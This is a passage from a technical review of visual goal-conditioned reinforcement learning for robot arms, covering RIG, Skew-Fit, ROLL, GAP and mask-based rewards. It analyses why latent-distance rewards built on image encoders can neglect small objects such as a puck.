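The policy pushes the puck to within 4.5 cm of its goal, so its input must include the puck's position, and its reward must have depended on the puck at least somewhat. The VAE therefore encoded the puck despite its small pixel area. No experiment in the paper isolates why, so the explanations below are inferences, some better supported than others.

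The arm in this scene has seven joints, but its hand moves only in a plane, so two numbers describe most of the variation in its pose. The puck's position takes two more. In the linear model at its lowest threshold, reducing the arm's components from six to two roughly doubles the puck's share of the squared distance. The supplement lists values of $\beta$ from about 1 to 10 as effective but doesn't give the latent size or the image size. For Visual Pusher, Pong and colleagues used an adapted version of the same network with 48 by 48 images and four latent dimensions, the same as the number of coordinates in the scene.

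Their $\beta$ of 20 for this task is not comparable with RIG's 5, because they trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy and do not say whether they summed or averaged it over the pixels. With RIG's cross-entropy loss, the example puck of 20 pixels stays above the activation threshold at $\beta = 5$.

The hand's short range may also have helped. If the hand moves within 10 cm, the images of the arm overlap heavily, so the average image already predicts much of the arm, and the arm's pixel variance is smaller than its area suggests. The puck's range is three times as long as the hand's in one direction and twice as long in the other.

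The puck may also have covered more of the image than the word "small" suggests. Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020), in *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, used RIG's reward to train a simulated Sawyer arm to arrange pucks 8 cm across. If a 48-pixel frame showed 40 to 60 cm of table, such a puck would cover roughly 30 to 70 pixels, or 1.4% to 3.1% of the image, compared with 0.5% for the puck in the worked example. Their system also moved pucks successfully. A second policy learned from the true object positions to turn instructions into latent goals, but the policy that controlled the arm learned from latent distances.

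RIG's VAE was trained on 10,000 images of a single scene with a fixed table and background, so nothing competed with the arm and the puck for latent capacity. A 2019 experiment suggests that this mattered, although its result has more than one possible cause. When Nair and colleagues gave the puck a new random colour in every episode, standard RIG never improved on its initial random policy. They attributed this to imagined goals that were impossible to reach, such as a red puck when only a blue one was on the table. The colour would also have taken up part of the latent code and added a term to the distance that no action could reduce. Their modified method encodes the first image of the episode separately, so the main code can represent what changes during the episode. It performed nearly as well as an oracle with access to the true state.

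Members of the same group later described RIG as a method for learning in a single environment. To handle new environments and objects, Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *What Can I Do Here?*, replaced the VAE with a more expressive autoencoder whose codes come from a learned codebook. They also changed the reward to −1 unless the latent distance is below a fixed threshold, because they wanted the policy to complete tasks fully. A policy that aligns only the arm then gets no partial credit if the misplaced puck keeps the distance above the threshold, but it gets the full reward if the puck's term is smaller than the threshold.

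The choice of training images may have mattered as much as their number. Nair and colleagues describe collecting them with a random policy, but Pong and colleagues, the same six researchers, state in another paper that RIG's VAE was pre-trained on images sampled uniformly from all states of the environment. The puck appears everywhere on the table equally often in uniform samples, but the arm may rarely touch it under a random policy. If the 20-pixel puck sat at its usual place in nine frames out of ten, its total pixel variance would fall from 20 to about 4. In the linear model, a component with less variance is more likely to collapse. However, encoding the puck's position would also take fewer nats on average, so a deep VAE would not necessarily drop it.

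Finally, the positions of the arm and the puck may be correlated in the goal images. A photograph taken just after a push shows the hand next to the puck, so a policy that copies the arm's pose may push the puck roughly into place. Half of RIG's training goals come from later frames of the same episode, where this can easily happen. But the correlation can't explain success on test goals in which the two positions are independent. Pong and colleagues evaluated their policies on goals sampled uniformly from all valid states and measured only the puck's distance from its goal position, and their best policies still learned to push it. Whether the correlation could explain the real-robot results depends on how the researchers chose the goal photographs, which the paper does not describe.

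### Skew-Fit

RIG can only propose goals that resemble the images it has already collected. If the puck has rarely left its starting position, most imagined goals show it there, so the robot has little reason to push it and collects few images of it elsewhere. Skew-Fit breaks this cycle by changing how RIG chooses goals.

It gives every visited image $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

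where $q(s)$ is the probability density that the current VAE assigns to the image. At $\alpha = -1$, an image that is half as likely receives twice the weight. Skew-Fit resamples the images according to these weights, trains the VAE on the result and uses it to set new goals, either by sampling codes from the VAE or by choosing resampled images. The new goals lead the robot to less familiar arrangements, and the process repeats. Under certain conditions, Pong and colleagues proved that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states.

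Skew-Fit thus also uses the VAE to estimate which images are rare. Neglecting the puck could help here. Suppose the code omits the puck and the decoder always draws it, slightly faded, at its usual place. An image with the puck elsewhere has a large reconstruction error and a low density, so Skew-Fit gives it a high weight. For the 20-pixel puck that stays in place in nine frames out of ten, with a summed squared error and $v = 1$, the log density is about 18 nats lower when the puck is displaced. At $\alpha = -1$, that multiplies the weight by tens of millions. The weighting can therefore bring more images of a displaced puck into the training set before the code contains its position.

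To compare Skew-Fit fairly with RIG, the researchers trained the VAE alongside the policy in both methods instead of pre-training it on uniformly sampled images. Without those images, RIG's imagined goals often showed the puck at its starting position, and its policy learned to reach only goals close to the start. On Visual Pusher, Skew-Fit roughly halved the puck's final distance from its goal compared with uniform sampling ($\alpha = 0$). The reward formula was the same, but Skew-Fit's VAE had trained on images in which the puck moved more often, so better goals and a better latent code may both have contributed.

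In Visual Pickup, the arm must lift a cube to a given height. After the first 100,000 steps, the number of lifts per step increased markedly with Skew-Fit but hardly rose with the other goal-setting methods. The researchers overlaid the cube with a larger sphere, which the arm could pass through, to make it "easier for the agent to see". They did not report results without the sphere, so its effect is unknown, but they evidently expected the cube's visible size to matter even with better goals.

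Skew-Fit also learned to open a real door, succeeding 95% of the time, while standard RIG began to open it only after five hours of training. A door fills far more of the image than a puck, so this result is weak evidence about small objects.

Skew-Fit kept both RIG's single VAE for the whole scene and its reward, the Euclidean distance between the VAE's codes. Better goals can ensure that the puck moves in the training images, but the arm and the puck still share one code and one distance. *ROLL* (2020) instead segmented the objects and trained a VAE on them separately, and it reports better final performance and faster learning than its baselines.

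## ROLL and later methods that segment the object first

ROLL ("reinforcement learning with object level learning") keeps most of Skew-Fit but computes the latent distance from images that contain only the object. The ROLL paper, from Carnegie Mellon University, also gives the clearest example of a small object being neglected, in which a Skew-Fit policy copied the arm's pose from the goal image but left the puck where it was.

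### Pushing a puck around a hurdle

The experiments in *ROLL* cover five simulated tasks with 48 by 48 pixel images. Three come from Skew-Fit: pushing a puck on an open table, opening a door and lifting an object. The other two add hurdles that divide the table into corridors. The puck starts in one corridor and must end up in another, at least 12 cm to the side. The hand's goal positions lie in the corridor where the puck started, so a goal image shows the arm on one side of the hurdle and the puck on the other. On an open table, a policy that matches the arm's pose in the goal image may push the puck roughly into place by accident, but the hurdles prevent this.

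With such goal images, the Skew-Fit policy aligned the arm and ignored the puck. The ROLL paper says this happened "always" in one passage and "often" in another, and gives no count. ROLL's policy aligned the puck and ignored the arm. Success was measured by the object's final distance from its goal, so the arm's pose did not count. Each learning curve was the median of six training runs. ROLL beat Skew-Fit by a large margin on every task except Door Opening, and Skew-Fit did especially badly on the two hurdle tasks.

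A rough calculation suggests why hurdles hurt so much. Suppose the squared latent distance is the sum of an arm term $A$ and a puck term $P$, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. A policy that aligns the arm at once and never touches the puck pays about $P$ per step, or $PT$ in total. A policy that pushes the puck into place and then returns the hand to its photographed pose pays up to $A+P$ for the $k$ steps this takes, and nothing afterwards. Pushing is the better choice only if

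$$\frac{P}{A+P} > \frac{k}{T},$$

that is, if the puck's share of the squared distance exceeds the fraction of the episode that the job takes. ROLL's pushing episodes last 50 steps. In the worked example of a linear VAE, the puck's share was 23% at the lowest threshold. Pushing then pays only if the robot finishes within 11 steps. At a share of 6.4%, it has to finish within three. If the reward is the plain distance instead of its square, the square root of the share takes the place of the share, and the limits rise to about 24 and 12 steps.

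On an open table, the push is short and the hand doesn't have to travel far afterwards, so pushing can be worthwhile even if the object accounts for only a small share of the distance. This would explain why RIG and Skew-Fit succeeded at pushing pucks there, although the same kind of encoder failed on the hurdle tasks. Removing the arm's term from the distance raises the object's share to 100%, and pushing is then worthwhile whenever the robot can finish before the episode ends.

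For each task, the researchers also plotted the latent distance between one goal image and each of a set of camera images against the object's true distance from its goal (for the door, the difference in angle). They did this with a scene encoder, trained on whole images, and an object encoder, trained on images of the object alone. In all five tasks, the object encoder's distance followed the true distance much more closely.

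Some of this gap would appear even if the scene encoder did not neglect the puck. Two images can show the puck in the same place and the arm in different poses, so any distance that includes the arm will look scattered when plotted against the puck's position. The plots therefore show that the arm's pose disturbs the reward, and the hurdle-task policies show that the disturbance was large enough to change what the robot learned.

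Door Opening is an exception, because both methods reached similar final performance even though the object encoder tracked the door's angle better there too. A door fills much of the image, so the scene encoder's distance probably already depended on it strongly enough. The Lifting result is harder to explain by visible size alone, because ROLL still did much better even though the object had the same large sphere drawn over it as in Skew-Fit.

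### Separating the object from the robot

ROLL finds the object by removing everything else from the image. The researchers' procedure needs no labelled images.

1. With no objects on the table, the robot moves at random while the camera records 2,000 images.
2. A standard background-subtraction program learns which values each pixel normally takes, as a mixture of bell curves. It classifies a pixel as foreground when its value falls outside that range. The robot is the only thing that moves, so the foreground in these images is the robot.
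3. These foreground masks serve as training labels for a second network, which learns to mark the robot's pixels in an image.
4. When someone puts an object on the table, the background program marks both the robot and the object as foreground, because neither belongs to the empty table.
5. Subtracting the robot network's mask from the foreground mask leaves the object mask. Applying it to the camera image gives a picture of the object alone.

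The researchers state that the method needs no prior information about the objects. However, the robot network, which was trained only on images without objects, worked better when they pasted artificial distractors into those images. They made the distractors from masks of objects similar to those in the tests, and proposed using objects from a general image collection in future.

The procedure also puts all objects into one mask. With a large box and a small puck on the table, the object encoder would reconstruct both with an ordinary pixel loss, so the box could dominate the loss and cause the encoder to neglect the puck, much as the arm did.

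### One encoder for the reward and one for the policy

ROLL trains two VAEs. The scene VAE encodes the whole camera image into a code $z_t$, which tells the policy where the arm and the objects are. The object VAE encodes the segmented image, and its codes determine the reward and the goals. If $z^s_t$ and $z^s_g$ are the object codes of the current and goal images, the reward is

$$r_t = -\|z^s_t - z^s_g\|^2,$$

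and the policy is $\pi(z_t, z^s_g)$. The policy still needs to see the arm, because it has to steer it, but the arm has no effect on the reward.

During training, the robot practises on goals sampled from the object VAE's prior, so each imagined goal specifies a position for the puck but no arm pose. At test time, a person supplies an ordinary goal image, which ROLL segments before encoding.

The object VAE has six latent dimensions, more than it needs to represent a puck on a table. ROLL samples its goals from the prior instead of fitting a distribution to the codes as RIG does, so any collapsed dimensions add a mismatch that no action can remove. But because the reward uses the squared distance, this mismatch shifts the reward by the same amount at every step and doesn't change which action is best.

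The scene VAE first trains on 2,000 images from a random policy, then continues to train on images from the robot's experience. The object VAE trains on 2,000 segmented images of the object placed at random positions and stays fixed afterwards.

The researchers pre-trained Skew-Fit's encoder on the same scene images as ROLL's scene VAE, but not on the images of the object at random positions. ROLL therefore had both more varied images of the object and a segmented reward, and the main comparison with Skew-Fit cannot separate their effects.

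On all three pushing tasks, both of ROLL's VAEs used $\beta = 20$ and a decoder variance of 1. In the linear model, removing the arm from the images does not change the variance of the puck's components, so a puck below the threshold in the scene encoder would stay below it in the object encoder. The object encoder clearly encoded the puck, which suggests that the scene encoder did too, unless the more varied positions or a stronger contrast with the blank background lifted the puck above the threshold only in the object encoder.

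ROLL's policy gives a further hint, because it gets the puck's current position only through the scene code. On the Hurdle-Top task, the puck starts anywhere in a 2 by 8 cm area, so a policy without that information would have trouble pushing the puck reliably, although the corridor walls help to guide it. The scene code therefore probably contained the puck's position, but the distance gave it too little weight.

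A smaller result is consistent with this. On the open table, increasing the scene code from four dimensions to six helped ROLL but made Skew-Fit slightly worse. The extra dimensions give the policy more information in both methods, but in Skew-Fit they also enter the reward, where they can give the arm more influence. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### When the arm hides the puck

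Segmentation creates a new problem, because the arm often blocks the camera's view of the puck and leaves few or no object pixels in the segmented image. An empty image has the same code wherever the puck is, so the reward no longer depends on the puck's position. Training the object VAE on many such images would also make it generate goals in which the object is partly hidden. In Hurdle-Top, which was designed to cause this occlusion, the arm largely covers the puck while pushing it towards the top of the image.

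Objects usually move smoothly, and the arm usually hides them for only a few frames, so a hidden puck is likely to be close to where it was last seen. ROLL therefore passes each object code through an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from one time step to the next. The reward uses the LSTM's output as the object's code.

An LSTM doesn't automatically learn to fill gaps, so the researchers trained it with a matching loss:

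1. Take a sequence of segmented images and let the LSTM produce codes $z^s_1, \dots, z^s_T$.
2. Pick one image, at time $t$, and delete half of the object's pixels at random.
3. Run the LSTM again on the altered sequence, which gives new codes $z^{s,*}_t, \dots, z^{s,*}_T$ from that time on.
4. Penalise the difference between the two sets of codes:

$$L_{\text{matching}} = \frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\|z^s_i - z^{s,*}_i\|^2 .$$

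To make this loss small, the LSTM must infer the object's position from the earlier frames. Giving every image the same code would also make the loss small, but a second loss prevents this by requiring the LSTM's output to match the object VAE's code. A similar matching loss on the object VAE itself, which has no memory, made training more stable.

To measure the effect, the researchers generated many puck trajectories in Hurdle-Top and deleted 85% of the puck's pixels in one random frame of each. They computed the code of the damaged frame, searched the undamaged frames for the one with the nearest code, and measured how far apart the puck was in the two frames.

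| Model | Mean error in the puck's position |
|---|---|
| LSTM with matching loss | about 1 cm |
| LSTM without matching loss | 2.2 cm |
| Object VAE alone | 3.1 cm |

The corridors on this table are 6 to 7 cm wide and the puck's goals span only 5 cm along the corridor, so an error of 3 cm is serious. The test was milder than a real occlusion, because 15% of the puck's pixels remained visible and only one frame was damaged. A goal image is a single photograph, so an LSTM has no earlier frames to use, and if the arm hides the puck, the goal remains undefined.

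The researchers then removed parts of ROLL on Hurdle-Top. Without the matching loss, the policy learned more slowly and its results varied greatly between runs. When they also removed the LSTM, it learned very poorly. When they kept the LSTM and the matching loss but replaced the object VAE with a scene VAE, the policy did not learn at all.

This last result is the strongest evidence that the object code matters, because memory alone was not enough to make the scene code work. But the replacement changed the reward, the imagined goals and the policy's goal input together, so it doesn't show which change caused the failure. The two results about memory come from the task with the heaviest occlusion. On the other hurdle task, where the arm rarely hides the puck, a very large weight on the VAE's matching loss made learning slightly worse.

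### What ROLL requires

ROLL assumes a static background and, in effect, a fixed camera. If someone moved the camera or left a cup on the table, the changed pixels would count as foreground and become part of the segmented object. Training the object VAE also requires images of the object in different positions, which are easy to collect in simulation. For a real robot, the paper suggests placing the object by hand and creating more images by shifting, rotating and cropping the originals.

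ROLL reports results for learned policies only in simulation, because the pandemic had closed off access to the laboratory and prevented tests on a robot. It also shows the segmentation working on real camera images, after adding depth camera measurements to deal with shadows and reflections.

Removing only the robot requires less preparation. In *Know Thyself*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) worked with planners that predict future camera images and compare them pixel by pixel with the goal image. They point out that these planners often match the robot's position and ignore the target objects.

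A robot knows its joint angles precisely, and its manufacturer supplies its shape. With a calibrated camera, these are enough to compute which pixels the robot covers, without training a segmentation network. Hu and colleagues used this robot mask to split the planning cost into two parts:

$$C = \lambda\,\|\hat r - r_g\| + \|\hat o_w - o_{w,g}\|,$$

where $\hat r$ and $r_g$ are the predicted and desired robot configurations, and $\hat o_w$ and $o_{w,g}$ are the predicted image and the goal image without the robot's pixels. Setting $\lambda = 0$ makes the planner ignore the robot's pose, so the goal photograph need not show a robot. Along one trajectory that does reach the goal, the ordinary pixel cost failed to fall as the robot made progress, while the split cost did. The remaining objects still count in proportion to their pixel area, however, so a small puck next to a large box would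 have the same difficulty as before.

### Encoding masks for planar pushing

Cong, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Vision-Proprioception Model for Robot Planar Pushing*, avoided both the arm and the occlusion by placing the camera under a transparent table. Their UR5 robot arm pushes objects across the table with a rod 6 mm thick. The objects are painted red, so a colour filter is enough to produce an object mask. To set a goal, a person puts the object where it should go, and the system makes a mask from the camera's picture.

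The VAE trains on 20,000 of these black-and-white masks, each 64 by 64 pixels, showing 18 objects in different poses. The policy receives the codes of the current mask and the goal mask together with the rod's position, which the robot computes from its joint angles. The image code therefore doesn't need to include the robot. Six latent dimensions worked best. Four were too few to describe an object's pose and shape, and ten made the policy harder to train.

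The researchers trained the policy in simulation with three different rewards and counted a push as successful if the object ended within 5 cm of its target:

- a reward of 0 when the object's true position was within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, which led to a 90% success rate, the best of the three;
- minus the latent distance between the two mask codes, which also produced a working policy;
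- minus the true distance between the object and its target, which failed.

ROLL's plots show that an object encoder's distance follows the true distance closely, and ROLL took this as a sign of a better reward. But in Cong and colleagues' experiment, the true distance itself was not a useful reward. Even a distance that tracks the object perfectly can guide learning badly, for instance if the robot has to let go of the object and move to its other side before it can make progress.

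The final policy was trained with a reward based on true positions from the simulator, so its success shows that mask codes are a good policy input but is weaker evidence for latent distance as a reward. The policy worked on the real robot without further training. Across seven objects, four of which were not in the training set, the mean final error was 3.1 to 5.5 cm, compared with 2.9 to 5.2 cm in simulation, though each push took several times longer.

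The largest error belonged to an unfamiliar concave object. Cong and colleagues concluded that the code contained the object's position but described its shape poorly. They also noticed that reconstructed masks put objects in the right place but blurred sharp corners and got some rotation angles wrong. The pixel loss may be partly responsible. Moving an object changes most of its mask's pixels, whereas a notch or corner changes only a few, so reconstructing an object's large features accurately again reduces the error most.

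The learning curves also include RIG, which did worse. But RIG received only the camera image and had to infer the robot's position from it, while the new method received the position directly, so the masks were not the only difference between the two methods.

### Live masks and a reward for size

More recent work drops the VAE and gives the mask directly to the policy. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera mounted near a robot arm's gripper. At every time step, a detector marks the target object's pixels in the current image, and this mask becomes a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. The policy receives the three latest frames, each 90 by 160 pixels.

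The mask identifies the object the robot should approach, but not where to put it. The method can therefore handle tasks such as "reach the apple", for which no picture of the desired outcome exists. A goal image of a puck in the far corner, by contrast, specifies where the object should end up.

The researchers also made the mask's size into a reward. If $R'$ is the fraction of the frame that the mask covers, the reward is

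$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10R'}} - 1 .$$

The reward is about 0.05 for a mask that covers 1% of the frame, 0.46 for 10%, and 0.99 for half. For small masks, it is roughly five times the covered fraction. The formula amplifies the small changes that occur while the object is still far away, which sped up training. The researchers also subtracted 1 at every step. Since the mask reward stays below 1, the total at each step is negative, so the robot can't gain by hovering near the object without finishing.

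In simulation, policies trained with this mask reward performed about as well as policies trained with the true distance to the object, and their training was more stable. Training with the mask reward still relied on the true distance, because under both rewards the episode ended with a bonus when the simulator measured the gripper within 10 cm of the object.

Shahriar and colleagues lead with a 99% success rate in reaching both familiar and new objects. The average was 99.9% over simulated trials with two kinds of robot arm, 15 training objects and five unseen objects. Success meant getting within 10 cm of the object in at most 150 steps. The policies received masks computed from the objects' true positions and learned from the true-distance reward, so the result supports using the mask as an input but does not test the mask-size reward. Policies that received the target's 3D coordinates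 did almost as well, at 98.9% and 98.8%.

Policies that received a close-up picture of the target learned poorly in the same experiments. In an earlier study from the same group, *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to grasp one of five objects and then tested it on three more. They varied how they specified the target object to the policy, and they counted contact with one side of the gripper as a successful grasp. For some tests they generated the masks with Grounding DINO, a pretrained network that finds objects named in a text prompt.

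| How the policy was told which object to grasp | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Label number | 13% | 20% |
| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Exact mask | 89% | 90% |
| Detector's mask, after training with exact masks | 90% | 67–82% |
| Detector's mask in training and testing | 21% | 22–28% |

The ranges cover tests with one to three objects on the table. For the policy trained on exact masks, each additional object lowered the success rate because the detector more often marked the wrong object.

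These comparisons are weak evidence about how a reconstruction-trained encoder treats a small object, because the pictures were generic images of an object, not of a desired arrangement of the scene, and no policy received a latent-distance reward. They do show that a mask in the current image is easier to use than a separate picture, since the policy does not have to learn to recognise each object.

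The mask reward did better than the true distance on picking objects up, which is a harder test. Shahriar and colleagues gave the reward only when the mask lay in the part of the image between the gripper's fingers, where an object has to be for a good grasp. With this reward, nine of 11 training runs reached a success rate above 90%. With the target's coordinates and the true-distance reward, only two did, and in the failed runs the gripper hovered near the object without grasping it. The distance reward gave the robot no incentive to line up its fingers. Both versions also received separate rewards for touching and lifting the object.

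On real robots, the mask method depends heavily on its detector. In *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues used masks from Grounding DINO to transfer a policy from simulation to a real arm. The arm came within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96% of 25 trials, and of new ones in 92%. They also trained a real arm from scratch to reach four stationary objects. It succeeded after 60,000 steps with the detector Detic but failed with Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO often marked things that were not the target, and the policy learned to seek out these false masks for their reward.

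### Pixel area in the mask reward

The mask-size reward measures progress by the mask's pixel area. This works because the camera moves with the gripper. An object's area in the image is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its distance from the camera, so the mask grows as the robot gets closer.

The reward still depends on the object's size. If an apple covers 10% of the frame at a given distance, an object half as wide covers 2.5% and gives a reward of 0.12 instead of 0.46. When the smaller object is far away, its mask may be only a few pixels, and approaching it changes the reward very little. Small objects no longer compete with the arm for latent capacity, but they still give the robot a weaker signal. The reaching results are not broken down by object size, so how much this hurts reaching is unknown.

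An object outside the camera's view has no mask, so it yields no reward wherever it is. In a simulated navigation task, a wheeled robot had to find a coloured sticker on a wall. The mask-based policy learned faster than one given the sticker's true position, but its final performance was slightly worse because it first had to turn until the sticker came into view.

With a fixed camera, the size reward is nearly useless for pushing. In the puck scene, a puck that covers 20 of 4,096 pixels gives a reward of about 0.02 wherever it is on the table. Shahriar and colleagues state that their reward assumes a camera that moves towards the target and that other set-ups need a different, task-specific use of the mask.

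One such use appears in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), which combines several rewards based on a detected object. The mask-area reward has limits. It is proportional to the area between 1,000 and 50,000 pixels and constant outside that range, so an object below 1,000 pixels gets the same reward however its size changes. Another term measures how far the object is from a target region of the image:

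$$r_{\text{dist}} = 1 - \tanh\!\Big(10\cdot\frac{D}{1000}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the distance in pixels between the centre of the object's bounding box and the centre of the region. At 100 pixels the reward is 0.24, for a puck and a pineapple alike. A distance between centres doesn't depend on how many pixels the object covers, as long as the detector finds it.

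## GAP: reconstructing only the difference from the goal

Object masks keep the robot from affecting the distance, but they need a reliable way to find the object in every image. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) introduced GAP, which needs no masks. GAP keeps the pixel loss but trains the decoder to reconstruct the goal image minus the current camera image, so anything that already matches the goal is zero in the target. The first author is Suraj Nair, not Ashvin Nair, who led the work on RIG.

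### Which prediction errors matter

GAP is a world model for planning. Researchers usually train such models to predict the whole next image. If the task is to pick up a pen from a cluttered desk, this loss gives the pen the same weight as everything else on the desk. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training optimises the accuracy of the model's predictions, while the user cares about how well the controller performs.

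In their survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it. In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) trained a video model with a squared pixel error, and again with an added perceptual loss. On a task that involved opening a slide on a desk, the added loss improved a standard score for video realism from 22.5 to 4.9 (lower is better), though two other image scores got slightly worse. Planning succeeded in 58% of attempts with the model trained on pixel error alone, and in 10% with the model trained with the added loss.

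Suraj Nair and colleagues worked out which errors a planner can tolerate. Suppose it chooses among $N$ action sequences. Sequence $i$ would really end with cost $c_i^*$, and the model predicts $\hat c_i$. The sequences are numbered so that $c_1^*$ is the lowest true cost. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and its choice is $\epsilon$-optimal if the true cost of that sequence is at most $c_1^* + \epsilon$. The theorem guarantees this under two conditions:

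$$|\hat c_1 - c_1^*| < \epsilon,$$

$$|\hat c_i - c_i^*| < (c_i^* - c_1^*) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } c_i^* > c_1^* + \epsilon .$$

In the proof, the first condition keeps the predicted cost of the best sequence below $c_1^* + \epsilon$. The second keeps the predicted cost of every bad sequence above $c_i^* - (c_i^* - c_1^* - \epsilon)$, which equals $c_1^* + \epsilon$, so no bad sequence can have a lower predicted cost than the best one. Sequences within $\epsilon$ of the best need no bound because choosing one is acceptable.

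For example, suppose the best plan leaves a puck 2 cm from its target and $\epsilon$ is 1 cm. The model must predict the outcome of a plan that ends 4 cm away to within 1 cm, but it can be wrong by up to 17 cm for a plan that ends 20 cm away. Errors do harm only if they overestimate the cost of the best plan or underestimate the cost of a bad one.

The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the cost reflects the task. Suraj Nair and colleagues define the cost as the squared distance between the final state and the goal, which is a pixel distance when the states are images. In the arm-and-puck scene, copying the arm's pose and ignoring the puck reduces this cost from 1,240 to 40. Even if the model's predictions are perfect, a plan that ignores the puck in this way is $\epsilon$-optimal for any $\epsilon$ of 40 or more, about 3% of the starting cost.

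To check the theorem, the researchers used a simple navigation task without images. An agent started in the middle of a unit square and had to get within 0.1 of a random goal. In each of 500 trials, the planner chose from 100 sampled action sequences. It had the exact model and the true costs, but the researchers added noise to ten sequences at a time, from the ten best to the ten worst. The workshop supplement to *Goal-Aware Prediction* gives four noise levels, with maximum values from 0.01 to 0.2.

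Noise on good sequences cut the success rate sharply, while noise on the worst ones changed almost nothing unless it was very large. When the noise was added directly to the costs, success rose almost linearly as the noise moved to worse sequences, except that noise on the ten best did less damage than this trend would suggest. This is presumably because a planner that misranks ten good plans still picks a good one. When the noise was added to the predicted positions instead, only errors in the ten best sequences hurt much, because a random displacement usually moves a predicted position away from the goal and so seldom makes a bad plan look good.

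### Training and planning with GAP

GAP should put its most accurate predictions near the goal. Training works as follows.

1. A robot records episodes with a random policy.
2. The algorithm cuts out a stretch of 30 steps and uses its last frame as the goal $s_g$. This is the relabelling trick from *Hindsight Experience Replay*, and it ensures that the recorded actions really do lead to the goal.
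3. The encoder receives the current frame $s_t$ and the goal together, as one input with six colour channels, and outputs a distribution over codes $z_t$.
4. A dynamics network predicts the next code $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action, then the code after that, and so on for $H$ steps.
5. From each code, the decoder rebuilds the difference image: $s_g - s_t$, then $s_g - s_{t+1}$, up to $s_g - s_{t+H}$.

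All three networks train at the same time for about 300,000 iterations. $H$ starts at 0 and increases by 1 every 50,000 iterations.

At test time, a person supplies the goal image. The encoder computes the current code from $(s_t, s_g)$ and the goal code from $(s_g, s_g)$, that is, from the goal image paired with itself. The correct difference image for this pair is blank, so the goal code stands for "nothing left to change". The planner then searches for the actions that minimise

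$$\sum_{h=1}^{15} \|z_{t+h} - z_g\|^2 .$$

GAP plans with the cross-entropy method, sampling 1,000 action sequences in each of three rounds and keeping the ten best each time. The robot executes all 15 actions of the best sequence and then plans once more.

The researchers expected two benefits. The target leaves out parts of the scene that already match the goal, so the model doesn't have to represent them. The difference also shrinks towards zero as the robot approaches the goal, which makes frames near the goal easier to predict. They expected GAP to help most when reaching the goal changes only a few of the things that can vary in the scene.

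Reconstructing only the difference from the goal saves latent capacity. Even with an ordinary encoder, an object that is in the same place in both images adds little or nothing to the latent distance, because its part of the two codes should be about the same. But the encoder still has to use some of the code to describe where the object is. The saving comes mainly from objects that move between episodes but not within them, since a decoder can learn the appearance of a fixed table without any help from the code.

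### Three blocks and a door

The main experiments used a simulated Sawyer arm, three coloured blocks, a door and 64 by 64 colour images. The training data were 2,000 random episodes of 50 steps, or 100,000 frames. The four test tasks, each specified by a goal image, were pushing one block into place, pushing two blocks into place, closing the door and opening it. The door tasks also had distractor objects on the table. A block had to end within 0.1 of its target (the supplement gives 0.08 for the single block), and the door within 30 degrees of its goal angle.

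The researchers compared GAP with three other methods on 200 trials per task:

- a standard latent dynamics model, which rebuilds the whole image and does not see the goal during training;
- an inverse model, which learns its latent space by predicting the action that led from one frame to the next;
- RIG, with a VAE trained on the same frames and a policy trained for a further 3 million steps.

GAP had the highest success rate on all four tasks. On three of them, it led every other method by 10 to 20 percentage points, according to the workshop version of *Goal-Aware Prediction*. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to push two blocks. With 200 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 points. A 10-point lead is therefore about two standard errors, and a 20-point lead is about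 four.

Two ablations each remove one part of GAP. In one, the encoder still sees the goal, but the decoder reconstructs the ordinary image. In the other, the model never sees the goal, and the decoder reconstructs the difference from the initial frame. Both did worse than GAP on three of the tasks, all except closing the door. The version without the goal was competitive on both door tasks. This fits the pixel-area explanation, since a door is large enough for an ordinary pixel loss to capture its motion, but the researchers did not vary object size.

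To see where the prediction errors fell, they also drew 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions on the single-block task, ran each in the simulator and compared the result with every model's prediction. According to the text, GAP had the highest average error over all 1,000 sequences, although a figure caption describes the errors as similar. On the ten sequences that ended closest to the goal, GAP had by far the lowest error. The version that predicted the difference from the initial frame did worse on these sequences.

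Example predictions show the same pattern. When the task was to push the green block, GAP predicted that block's motion better than the standard model on a successful sequence. In a sequence where the arm hit the other blocks instead, the standard model predicted their motion, while GAP predicted that they would stay still. This error is harmless if success depends only on the green block.

The choice of training goals may explain part of the pattern. During training, the goal image always shows where the recorded actions left each block, so a model could learn to predict that blocks go wherever the goal image shows them, whatever the robot does. Its predictions would then be accurate for sequences that reach the goal and poor for the others, as GAP's were. It would also underestimate the costs of bad sequences, which is the harmful direction under the theorem. GAP's success rates suggest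 that any such bias did not outweigh the benefits, but the researchers did not measure it.

### A small spoon in recorded video

To test GAP on more cluttered scenes, the researchers combined it with SVG, a video prediction model, and trained the combined model on recordings from real robots in the BAIR robot dataset and RoboNet. The encoder received the goal and the current difference from it, and the model predicted the next difference. The goal was again the last frame of each recording.

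In one BAIR recording, the arm moves a small spoon. Ordinary SVG predicted only the arm's motion, while SVG with GAP predicted the motion of both. In other BAIR examples, SVG blurred out a water gun and a background object that GAP kept. These examples are hand-picked, but they show small objects disappearing from the predictions of a model trained with a pixel loss on real video.

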